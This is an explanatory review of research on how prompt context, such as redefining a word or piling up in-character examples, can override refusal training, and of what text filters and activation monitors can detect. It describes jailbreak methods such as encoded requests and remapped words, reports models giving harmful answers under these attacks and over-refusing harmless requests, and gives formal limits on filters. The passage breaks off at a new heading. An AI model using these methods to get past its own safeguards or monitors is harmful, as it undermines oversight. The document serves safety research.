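# How context can override safety training in language models, and what internal readings and text filters can detect

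## How a language model reads a word, and how it is trained to refuse

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It produces a reply by repeatedly choosing a piece, adding it to the passage and predicting again. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build chat assistants on these models and train them to refuse some requests, including those for help with weapons or fraud. To refuse a request, the model has to connect something in it with harm. That connection depends on what the words mean, which the model works out anew in every text.

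Suppose a text uses "letter" wherever "mouse" belongs, as in "the letter eats crumbs" and "the cat chases the letter." A program that searches the text for "mouse" finds nothing, but a model may start to treat "letter" as the small grey animal if the text also states that one word stands for the other, or keeps up the odd usage long enough. One strange sentence is probably too little. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) found that a single such sentence had almost no effect by itself on the model tested, whereas an outright redefinition raised the new word's probability from 0% to 59%. If the replaced word named something the model has learned to refuse, the refusal might depend on the meaning or on the word itself.

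### From a fixed vector to a meaning in context

A model first cuts text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and converts each token into a list of numbers called a vector. At this point, "mouse" has the same vector in a sentence about cats as in a sentence about computers. Earlier language software such as Word2Vec and GloVe used only these fixed vectors. Storer and Zimmerman (2026), in *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, note that one fixed vector is a poor representation of a word with several senses, such as "run" or "bank".

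Current models send the vectors through a stack of layers, successive processing stages that number a dozen in a very small model and 64 in one of the mid-sized models discussed below. The vector that represents a token at a given layer is its hidden state. Each layer changes the hidden states mainly through attention, a calculation that lets one token take in information from others. For token $i$ the layer computes a "query" vector $q_i$, and for every token $j$ that it may consult, a "key" $k_j$ and a "value" $v_j$. The match between query and key sets a weight,

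$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The weights for token $i$ add up to one, and the layer adds the weighted mix $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$ to the token's hidden state (after some further arithmetic that does not matter here). So when "cat" and "cheese" stand before "mouse", some of their content flows into the hidden state of "mouse", and a few layers later that hidden state represents something closer to an animal in a kitchen than to a dictionary entry.

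In the models behind chat assistants, attention lets a token draw on the text before it but not the text after it. The sentences that give "letter" or "mouse" a new meaning therefore have to come before the question that uses the word. When the model reaches "letter" in a question, the hidden states of that token can draw on every earlier odd use of the word.

Storer and Zimmerman tracked this gathering of meaning word by word in RoBERTa, an older model whose attention runs in both directions. They fed it garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong first parse and then force a second. As each new word arrived, they recomputed the vector of one chosen token and recorded how far it had moved. The movement was disturbed around the point where the first parse breaks down, and then recovered. A classifier could use these movements to tell garden-path sentences from plain versions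 of the same sentences, but not after the researchers shuffled the order of the movements. Even the vector of an ordinary word early in the sentence carried the signal, so a token's vector holds a good deal of information about the whole utterance as well as its own word.

*Trick or Neat* (2025), a study of ambiguous sentences, tested how deep in the model ambiguity becomes detectable. It trained probes, small classifiers that each read one property from hidden states, on several layers. The probes could not detect ambiguity at the input to the first layer. By layer 6, probes on the last noun reached an accuracy of 0.83 in Llama-3 and 0.93 in Gemma, and they improved in later layers. Probes on the first verb did poorly at every depth, as expected, since that verb comes before most of the evidence.

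In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) examined how language models separate two senses of the same word. They put words such as "mouse" (animal or device) and "bank" (river or money) into paired sentences and measured the cosine distance between the word's two hidden states at every layer of three models. Cosine distance is zero when two vectors point the same way and grows as the angle between them widens. In the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B, the median distance rose from 0.38 in early layers to 0.63 in the middle, then fell to 0.42 in late ones. It also rose and then fell in GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. However, the next-word predictions in the two contexts kept diverging up to the final layers.

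To test which hidden states affected the output, Scott and colleagues replaced the word's hidden state in one sentence with its hidden state from the other, at the same layer. After a swap in Qwen's early layers, about 23% of the ten most likely next tokens matched those for the sentence that supplied the hidden state. The share rose to about two thirds for the middle layers and 95% for the late layers. I would give the last figure little weight, because a swap close to the output leaves little processing that could undo it.

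The middle-layer figure is more informative because it shows that a word's hidden state carries most of what its context has contributed well before the final layer. However, in a few of the study's sentence pairs, the words that clarify the meaning come after the ambiguous word ("The bank of the river was muddy"). Backward-only attention cannot use those later words when processing "bank", so part of the measured distance probably comes from how the sentences open.

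*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to identify the sense of a word in Gemma-12B. Their accuracy dipped in the middle layers and recovered only partly, with late layers no better than early ones, so meaning does not simply become clearer with depth. The representations of two senses can be far apart in a layer where a simple probe still has trouble identifying them. Any claim that a model "has" a meaning at a given layer therefore depends on how it is measured.

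### What a prompt can change

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how each layer transforms hidden states. The text in a prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, a model given a few examples of an invented sorting rule will often apply the rule to the next item.

Remapping is the use of context to give a word a meaning different from its usual one. It relies on the same attention that distinguishes river banks from money banks, but the task is harder. For "bank", context only has to select between two senses that the model met many times in training. To make "letter" mean "mouse", it has to give the word a sense it never had, against everything the model learned to associate with it. The new sense lasts only as long as the prompt and doesn't carry over to a new conversation.

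### How training produces refusal

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of documents. It can then continue almost any text, including harmful text. Safety training comes afterwards and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. It is usually part of a broader stage that also teaches the model to follow instructions and be useful.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes the standard methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies, including some refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a score, and further training pushes the assistant towards high-scoring replies. Direct preference optimisation skips the scoring model and trains directly on the chosen and rejected replies. Constitutional AI has models critique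 or rank replies against principles that people wrote. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes pretraining followed by training towards the values in a written constitution. All of these methods train the model towards a proxy for good behaviour on a limited set of examples, and its behaviour elsewhere depends on how it generalises.

The training method affects how often a model refuses both harmful and harmless requests. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares three ways of teaching refusal to the same pretrained models: imitation, imitation of replies that reason about safety before deciding, and a preference method called ORPO. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests in plain and disguised forms, the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 65.5% of the time. Imitation reduced that to 34.3%, reasoning to 6.7%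 and ORPO to 1.2%, though ORPO used a differently built dataset, so the comparison is not perfectly matched. But refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming rose from 6.0% to 59.6% with imitation and to 34.4% with ORPO. Reasoning also lost most of its advantage over imitation on a second set of disguised requests, further from the training data, where the reasoning-trained model failed 45.3% of the time and the imitation-trained model 47.8%.

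Safety training also changes one part of the reply in particular, the opening. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions. When they started its replies with a short apology and refusal, that share fell to 2.1%. A pretrained model already tends to finish a refusal that has begun, because that is how such sentences continue in ordinary text, so safety training only needs to add the opening.

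To check whether safety training had in fact taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the safety-trained and pretrained models token by token along harmful replies. Their yardstick was the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For every token $v$ that could come next, take the probability $p(v)$ that the safety-trained model gives it and the probability $q(v)$ from the pretrained model, and add up

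$$\sum_v p(v)\,\bigl[\ln p(v) - \ln q(v)\bigr].$$

The sum is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ. It was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. A model changed mainly in its first few tokens can still look safe, because the probability of a harmful reply $h$ to a request $x$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token: $p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\, p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$. If training reduces the first factor to zero, the product is zero even if the second factor has not changed. Ordinary training does little to change the second factor. People do not write example replies that start to comply and then break off, and a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the bad openings that a score could penalise.

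Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that the later tokens of a refusal contribute little to training. Training changes weights most where the model's predictions are uncertain, and once a response begins with "I cannot help", the pretrained model predicts the rest of the refusal with confidence. They prove that if the model gives each later token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, the sensitivity of its predictions to the weights stays below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ for some constant $C$. The probabilities they measured in real models were lower than the theorem assumes, around 0.5, and at $\epsilon = 0.5$ the bound is simply $C$, which is too loose to rule anything out. Their measurements do show confidence rising sharply after the opening tokens, which fits the argument but doesn't prove that it is the whole cause.

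More varied training can change this. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on ordinary tasks mixed with 256 examples of replies that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal. When a harmful reply had already begun, the original model continued it in 42% to 57% of cases and the retrained model in 3% to 5%. The retrained model was slightly less useful in general. Their models are old now, but *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current safety training as concentrated on the first few tokens.

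When a word such as "letter" has been remapped, the model's interpretation of it has to affect the first few tokens of the reply, or the usual refusal may never start.

### Three places to stop a request

The model's own refusal comes from its weights. Developers also add safeguards outside the model, which can block a request the model would have answered.

A text filter checks the words of a prompt, a reply or both. It may be a list of forbidden terms, but the more capable filters are themselves language models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that adding such filters to Anthropic's Claude raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased compute by 23.7%. An activation monitor checks the model's hidden states while it processes text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested a simple one, a probe on the hidden states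 of Claude Sonnet 4 at all layers. The probe and a small text filter made fairly independent errors, and combining them could be more robust than using the filter alone, at about a hundredth of the compute.

Anthropic's releases show how separate these layers of defence are. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, have identical weights, but vetted users of Mythos get looser safeguards in fields such as biology. An outside safeguard does not have to produce a refusal. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a system that hands some biology questions to a less capable model, and an update that cut how often this happens by about 85% so that fewer harmless questions would be handed over.

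When a prompt remaps a word, a text filter receives the substitute, such as "letter", and must infer its meaning from the surrounding text, as the protected model does. A filter on the output has the same problem if the reply keeps the substitute word. An activation monitor has an advantage, since the new meaning may already be present in the hidden states, but a probe trained on ordinary wording may not respond to it. Input and output also need separate checks. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) distinguishes refusing a harmful instruction from withholding harmful text, and reports that some models failed at one or the other, sometimes by refusing a task that was harmless in itself.

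### Four explanations and what they predict

One possible reason a model answers a remapped request that it would refuse in plain words is that the new meaning forms in a later layer than the one where the model settles whether to refuse. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (2025) reports that a redefined word still had its ordinary meaning at the layer where researchers read the refusal direction (the line in the space of hidden states whose removal stops a model refusing), and took on the new meaning in later layers. If this timing is the cause, the new meaning should form earlier in remapped requests that the model refuses than in those it answers, and making it form earlier should restore refusals. However, the layer where a refusal signal is easiest to read need not be the layer where the outcome becomes fixed, and Nguyen and colleagues found the strongest causal effects on refusal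 in late layers in all three of their models.

Alternatively, the model may recognise the harm but still not refuse. Recognising harm and refusing would then be partly separate processes, and remapping would break the link between them. A probe for harmfulness should then respond to a remapped request even when the model complies, which would help activation monitors. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) offers a hint of this separation outside remapping. It inserted a marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into harmful replies, and found that the hidden states there separated harmful from harmless text more clearly as the reply grew longer, even though the model kept writing.

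Another explanation is that training sets how strongly a model tends to refuse, and evidence in the context can outweigh that tendency. If so, refusals should gradually become rarer as examples of the new usage increase, and more common again when the context includes evidence for the old meaning. A more heavily trained refusal should also take more examples to overcome. A sudden switch after a fixed number of examples, regardless of training, would count against the simplest version of this explanation.

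The oldest of the four explanations is that safety training never covered such inputs. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed it in *Jailbroken* and called the problem mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities that its safety training never reached. Their clearest example used a standard way of encoding text as strings of characters. GPT-4 refused nearly all of 32 harmful requests in plain English, but gave a harmful answer to 34% of them when both request and reply were encoded. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for 3%, and its other replies were mostly muddled because it could not decode the text. Since GPT-4's greater ability had made it more vulnerable, Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not fix the problem by itself. They also argued that a safeguard has to be about as capable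 as the model it protects, because a filter cannot flag a message it cannot decode.

They also described a second failure, competing objectives, in which training to be helpful and to continue text smoothly conflicts with training to be safe. This resembles the idea of context outweighing training, except that both sides of the conflict come from training. All their models are long out of date, and they had no access to the training data, so they could only infer from the models' behaviour that safety training had missed encoded text. Their results for Claude v1.3 support that inference. The model had apparently been trained against harmful role play and refused every role-play attempt, yet for every request in the set, some other method worked. If remapped requests get through because safety training didn't cover them, training on some remapped words should restore refusal for other remapped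 words, and do less for other kinds of unfamiliar input.

These explanations can all be true. If safety training never included redefined words, nothing in it would have made refusal depend on a meaning that forms late, so a gap in coverage could cause the timing problem. Many examples in the context could establish the new meaning, and the model could recognize the harm only in its last layers, too late to trigger a refusal. Which explanations hold affects what would help. A monitor trained on ordinary harmful requests should also catch remapped ones if the model's hidden states mark them as harmful, but will miss them otherwise.

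## Mathematical accounts of context competing with training

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, makes precise the idea that context can outweigh training. On the Bayesian account of in-context learning, a model acts as if it weighed several hypotheses about the kind of text in its context. The text might be a nature diary, a spy story, or a passage in which "letter" means mouse. Pretraining sets the probability of each hypothesis before the text begins. Each sentence raises the probability of the hypotheses under which it was likely and lowers the probability of the rest. The model's next-token prediction is the average of the predictions under each hypothesis, weighted by the hypotheses' current probabilities.

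### How the odds build up

Take two hypotheses. Under $H_1$, "letter" means mouse in this text, and under $H_0$ it has its ordinary meaning. After sentences $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(H_0 \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_0)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid H_1)}{P(x_i \mid H_0)}.$$

The left side is the posterior odds, the probability of the new meaning divided by that of the old one, given the sentences so far. The first term on the right is the prior odds, the same ratio before any of the sentences. Each factor in the product is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a sentence is if "letter" means mouse than if it doesn't. "The letter eats crumbs" has a high ratio, while "The letter was under the table" has a ratio near 1 because it fits both meanings. Odds of $o$ correspond to a probability of $o/(1+o)$.

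Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 999 and each sentence doubles them. Five sentences bring the odds to 32 to 999, a probability of about 3%. Ten bring them to 1,024 to 999, or about 51%, and fifteen bring the probability to 97%. The probability stays low at first, then climbs steeply and levels off, even though every sentence multiplies the odds by the same amount. If the prior odds are about a thousand times lower, at 1 to 999,999, reaching 51% takes twenty sentences, only ten more than before.

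If safety training only lowers the prior odds that a model will comply with a harmful request, the same small number of extra sentences in the prompt can offset each further thousandfold reduction. Only prior odds of exactly zero would hold no matter how much evidence the context supplied.

Xie and colleagues gave this account its first proof in 2022. According to *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), they showed that an ideal predictor trained on a mixture of simple random processes can learn from context by implicit Bayesian inference, provided that the processes are different enough to tell apart and meet some regularity conditions. The theorem does not cover arbitrary prompts in ordinary language. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra later found that small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can closely match exact Bayesian predictions on controlled tasks.

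### What safety training changes

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned the same arithmetic into a theorem about safety training. They treat a model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part,

$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+,$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad part before any prompt. The proof assumes that the bad part behaves badly whatever the prompt. It also assumes that a sentence typical of the bad part favours it over the good part, on average, by at least a fixed amount $\beta$, measured as a Kullback-Leibler divergence. Then there is a prompt of

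$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

sentences that brings the model's average behaviour within $\epsilon$ of the level assumed for the bad part. In the "letter" example, $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is about 6.9 and $\beta$ is about 0.69, so the first term gives the same ten sentences. On these assumptions, training that leaves $\alpha$ above zero cannot rule out such prompts. It can make them longer, and Wolf and colleagues note that a cap on prompt length could in theory serve as protection.

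Other common precautions also increase the prompt length needed to produce bad behavior, but a long enough prompt can still produce it. Putting fixed good instructions before the user's message increases the required length in proportion to the length of those instructions. Choosing the best of $n$ replies adds only $\ln n/\beta$. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for the good part, so a user has to supply more text than in a single prompt.

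For Llama-2 models, Wolf and colleagues estimated $\ln(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $\beta$ at 5 to 20. With a $\beta$ of 20, a single sentence multiplies the odds by nearly 500 million, compared with a doubling in the "letter" example. In a test on agreeableness, the ratio $\ln(1/\alpha)/\beta$ came to about three sentences for Llama-2-13B-Chat, close to the length at which its behaviour did change. However, nobody can extract the two parts from a real model. The researchers used the chat model itself and a copy trained towards the opposite behaviour as stand-ins, and the real parts, if a model has any, may be harder to tell apart.

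They also found that $\beta$ was about five times smaller in the pretrained model than in the safety-trained one. Safety training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but also make each example of it stronger evidence, though Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture. The second effect could offset the first. If training cut the prior odds a thousandfold but made each sentence quadruple the odds instead of doubling them, ten sentences would still be enough, since $4^{10} = 2^{20}$.

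Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tried to separate a change in the prior from a change in what the model knows. They derived a formula for the probability of the next example after $n$ examples of the same kind,

$$p_n = w_n P^+ + (1-w_n)\,P^-, \qquad \frac{w_n}{1-w_n} = \frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-}\left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^{Kn}.$$

Here $w_n$ is the current probability of the hypothesis that fits the examples, $\rho^+$ is its prior and $\rho^-$ is the prior of the alternative. $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the probabilities of the next example under the two hypotheses, and $K$ sets how much one example counts. Each example multiplies the odds by $(P^+/P^-)^K$. Training should lower $\rho^+$ if it only makes a behaviour less likely at the start, and $P^+$ if it removes the ability.

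The first experiments used small models trained from scratch on strings of symbols from five random processes. The researchers then fine-tuned these models to favour one process and tested whether examples in the prompt could make them predict the others again. Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning mostly shifted the prior and left the models' knowledge of the suppressed processes intact. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before examples stopped working. Direct preference optimisation changed more than the prior. It altered the models' probabilities for all five processes, including the favoured one, and the formula fitted worse as that training continued.

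Arora and colleagues then studied seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and compared one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, with its pretrained version. Instruction tuning had lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviours, but with enough examples in the prompt, the fitted probability of those behaviours still rose to its maximum.

A logistic curve with no theory behind it fit the seven models about as well as Arora and colleagues' formula, with an average error of 0.160 against 0.163, so the fit gives no special reason to think the formula is right. The formula did predict better on the synthetic data, where, fitted to the first 5% of each curve, it had an error of 0.049 on the rest, against 0.062 for the best rival. Arora and colleagues claim only that Bayesian learning is compatible with what the models did. The evidence that training changes little beyond the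 prior is indirect, because the prior is a parameter inferred from the shape of a curve. For real models, the before-and-after comparison also covers only one pair.

### Diminishing returns

The main follow-up drops the assumption that every example counts equally. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write the log of the odds as

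$$\ln o = b + \gamma N^{1-\delta} + a\,m.$$

The constant $b$ is the log of the prior odds, $N$ is the number of examples, and $\gamma$ is the weight of the first example. The exponent $\delta$ sets how quickly later examples come to count less, and at $\delta = 0$ they count as much as the first. The last term is the effect of steering, which adds a vector of size $m$ to the model's hidden states, and $a$ is the effect per unit of size.

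Bigelow and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would make various statements, after up to 128 earlier answers that fit a persona, such as a narcissist or someone who believes life has no meaning. They fitted the formula at some steering strengths and used it to predict the answers at others, with a correlation of 0.98, and the number of examples at which the model adopted the persona, with a correlation of 0.97. Steering moved the whole learning curve to the left or right, as a change of prior should. Results were similar on a task closer to remapping, in which the labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news had swapped meanings.

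With diminishing returns, a strong prior is much harder to overcome. If the number of doublings grows only with the square root of the number of sentences, an exponent chosen here for easy arithmetic, ten doublings take 100 sentences and twenty take 400. Overcoming a thousandfold stronger prior therefore takes 300 extra sentences instead of ten. The change is also more gradual. With prior odds of 1 to 999, the rise from 3% to 97% runs from the 25th sentence to the 225th, a span of 200 sentences instead of ten. Bigelow and colleagues stress that behaviour can still change abruptly near the crossover, and that predicting the crossover would help safety work.

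The fit is impressive, but the formula has four adjustable numbers, and the researchers fitted it to averages over many prompts. They tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, mostly on yes-or-no questions. The formula covers only two competing concepts at a time. On another small model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

Two later papers looked for the same drift in other measurements. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), a model given no instruction about a role at first assigned low probability to the tokens of text written in that role. The probability then rose towards the level of a model told about the role from the start. The paper calls the Bayesian reading of this pattern speculative. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) expressed hidden states as blends of several persona vectors. As statements from one persona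 accumulated, its share of the blend rose to 0.96 on average, which is the direction Bayes' rule predicts. The paper could not check whether the size of the rise also matched, because nobody knows a pretrained model's true prior over personas.

### Where the account breaks down

Multiplying likelihood ratios assumes that the sentences are independent once the hypothesis is fixed, which is rarely true of real text. If a text repeats "the letter eats crumbs" with a different food each time, the tenth sentence is nearly predictable from the first nine whatever "letter" means, so its ratio is close to 1. Sentences also differ greatly in how much evidence they provide. Goworek and Dubossarsky's outright redefinition, which took a new word to 59% in one step, would have had to multiply prior odds of 1 to 999 by about 1,400, while their single strange sentence had almost no effect. The number of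 examples in a prompt is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence it contains.

A more basic test is whether models update like Bayesians at all. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian's current prediction must equal the average of its later predictions. If it now expects heads with a probability of 30%, further tosses may push that figure up or down, but it cannot expect in advance to end up at 40%. This is called the martingale property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found that language models satisfied it on short sequences but drifted away from it on longer ones. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) starts from this violation and tracks how a model's probabilities change as it conditions on its own output. Models therefore fail this test on long inputs, and the Bayesian account's most worrying predictions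 for safety are about long prompts full of examples.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested stated beliefs instead. Models played twenty questions about animals and classified invented proteins, reporting their probabilities after each piece of evidence. Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the right answer than an exact Bayesian agent. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact Bayesian result on the simpler protein task. These findings don't refute the Bayesian account, because a model's next-token predictions could roughly follow Bayes' rule even if its stated probabilities do not. They do suggest that models that reason before answering may follow different curves from those Arora and Bigelow measured.

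Some failures to adopt remapped labels look like the effect of a very strong prior but may have another cause. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave models of 1 to 12 billion parameters a few examples with inverted labels. The examples made the models less accurate, and the models never answered correctly under the inverted meanings. Krishna Kumar concludes that a few examples cannot override label meanings at this scale. The Bayesian account could explain this result, since a few examples should barely shift a very strong prior, and Bigelow and colleagues did see models adopt swapped labels in longer prompts. But the account is hard to refute if it attributes every failure to a prior that cannot be measured.

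The account also depends on what pretraining contained. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) trained transformers on artificial sequences and found that their predictions approached those of a well-informed Bayesian. The paper predicts that this match will break where pretraining data are not fresh draws from a stable family of sources, because there is then no Bayesian ideal to imitate. It also notes that predicting as well as a Bayesian does not prove that a network computes posterior probabilities internally.

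The odds formula obscures a further difficulty with remapping, which is that a remapped request involves two hypotheses. One is that "letter" stands for something else, and the other is that this is a text in which the assistant complies. More examples raise the odds of the new meaning, but not necessarily the odds of compliance. If the new meaning is harmful, they may lower the odds of compliance, so that refusals become more common as the context grows. Unlike sentences about a letter eating crumbs, the examples in the persona experiments were direct evidence about conduct, because they were themselves answers in character. The prediction that refusals fade as examples accumulate therefore holds only where the examples change the model's estimate of what an assistant will do.

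### Formal limits on filters

Filters outside the model have provable limits too, under assumptions that decide how much the proofs matter in practice.

A short program can enforce a rule about form, such as a list of banned phrases, without error. Remapping gets past the list only because whoever wrote it wanted to block a meaning, whatever the wording. To study rules about meaning, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, began with computer programs, which models both read and write. They applied Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can always tell from a program's text whether the program has a given kind of behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do. For any other behaviour, the problem is undecidable, so no filter can judge every program correctly. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which have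 limited memory and bounded inputs and outputs.

Their second result does cover replies of bounded length. It assumes that a model can rewrite its reply in any reversible way, that the recipient may know how to reverse the rewriting, and that the filter has no access to that method. It also requires the filter to forbid every rewritten version of a forbidden text. Any text could then be a rewritten forbidden text, so a consistent filter has to permit everything or nothing. This conclusion depends mostly on the last requirement, which would forbid a weather forecast because some conceivable reader could turn it into something dangerous. Few developers would hold a filter to that standard.

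Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce every finite string, a filter that never wrongly blocks or allows an output exists if and only if some algorithm can decide the rule it enforces. For an undecidable rule, every filter errs on infinitely many outputs. If a filter erred on only finitely many, a lookup table could correct them, and the corrected filter would decide the rule. One of their examples is a rule against messages that lead the recipient to a harmful act. The proof for that rule assumes a recipient who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, and Amer and colleagues note that it is not a theorem about persuading people.

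A filter that makes infinitely many errors can still make them rarely. Amer and colleagues show that, for any given pattern of use, some filter blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones with a frequency as low as one likes. A finite list of texts covers nearly all of what the model will produce, so the filter can pass the permitted texts on the list and block everything else. This proves that such a filter exists, but if the rule is undecidable, no single method can build one for every list. A low average error rate also gives little protection against an attacker, because a filter that errs on one ordinary output in a million can fail every time against someone who has found the error.

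Exact enforcement remains possible in some cases. For outputs of bounded length, an exact filter exists in principle, however hard it may be to find. If the harm lies in a specified action, such as a command to a device, a monitor that sees every action and can block it will prevent that action without judging any text. For rules about meaning, Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate and the kind of use and adversary it applies to.

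Because real systems are finite, the amount of computation a filter needs matters more than decidability. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers a filter that runs much faster than the model and cannot see inside it when in use. It proves that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model and some source of harmful prompts for it that no such filter can tell apart from the innocent source. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic puzzles cannot be solved in less than a set amount of computing time. A companion theorem extends the limit to output filters, even ones that run for longer than the model, but it uses a definition of harm constructed to make filtering hard.

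Ball and colleagues conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model. Their theorems support a narrower claim, that some models exist that no fast outside filter can protect. They grant that the model in the main proof may behave in a contrived way, but answer that contrived weaknesses in cryptography often become real. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum network contracts that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. The precedent is a good reason not to dismiss the result, but it doesn't show how often today's filters fail.

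Ordinary remapping is a much milder disguise than the one in the proof, because the sentences that redefine "letter" appear in plain words in the prompt. Only measurement can show whether a given filter is capable enough to use them.

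## Experiments that give harmless words new meanings

When a model answers a remapped harmful request, it may have missed the new meaning and answered about the ordinary one, or it may have understood the new meaning and still not refused. Harmless words let researchers test whether the model understands the new meaning separately from whether it refuses. The experimenter chooses what each word stands for, so every question has a known right answer. The model has nothing to refuse, so a wrong answer suggests that it had trouble with the new meaning. If the experimenter pairs words and meanings at random, the model is also unlikely to have seen the pairing in training.

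### Swapped labels

Early experiments swapped the labels in a classification task. A typical prompt lists film reviews, each marked "positive" or "negative", and ends with an unmarked review for the model to label. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in the examples but still scored answers by the labels' ordinary meanings. A model that followed the reversal would score below the 50% expected from guessing, while one that ignored it would keep its usual accuracy.

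With 16 examples per label, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with every label reversed. The original GPT-3 models never scored clearly below chance, so the examples could cancel the labels' ordinary meanings but not replace them. Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override what a label means. But they counted every original GPT-3 model as small, including one with about 175 billion parameters, because it behaved like the smaller ones, so training probably matters as well as size.

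Their comparison of two versions of Google's PaLM supports this. The pretrained version's accuracy fell as low as 31% when all the labels were reversed, while Flan-PaLM, which was also instruction-tuned, never fell below chance. Yet Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM when the labels were nonsense words such as "foo" and "bar". Instruction tuning had improved its ability to learn new labels, but had increased its reliance on ordinary meanings even more.

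Further training can again weaken the pull of labels' usual meanings. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) trained instruction-tuned models on tasks whose labels were arbitrary symbols. On some datasets, the retrained models could follow reversed labels, although that training had included none. Extra examples in the prompt may not be enough for small models. Krishna Kumar cites earlier work in which even hundreds of examples did not reliably override label meanings.

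Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how pretrained models of 3 to 4 billion parameters learn invented labels. Each layer of a model runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. In the middle layers, about twenty heads copy the class of each example sentence (such as compliment or complaint) into the hidden state of the label that follows it. When the model reaches the unlabelled sentence, about ninety heads in the upper layers find the labels whose stored class matches that sentence's and copy them into the answer.

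To test this account, the researchers replaced one example sentence with a sentence of the other class, which cut the odds of the right label against the wrong one by a factor of about 18. When they kept the original sentence and transferred only the changed attention keys at the label tokens in nine upper layers, the odds fell by a factor of about 10. A replacement sentence of the same class changed the odds by less than a tenth.

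When the labels were ordinary words for the classes, these heads carried only the part of the answer that followed the examples. The influence of the words' usual meanings came from elsewhere in the model. The old meaning therefore remains and competes with the new one to determine the answer. Gao and Gao also studied one family of models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The better a model followed reversed labels, the more strongly another group of heads suppressed the ordinary meaning.

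### Words on a map

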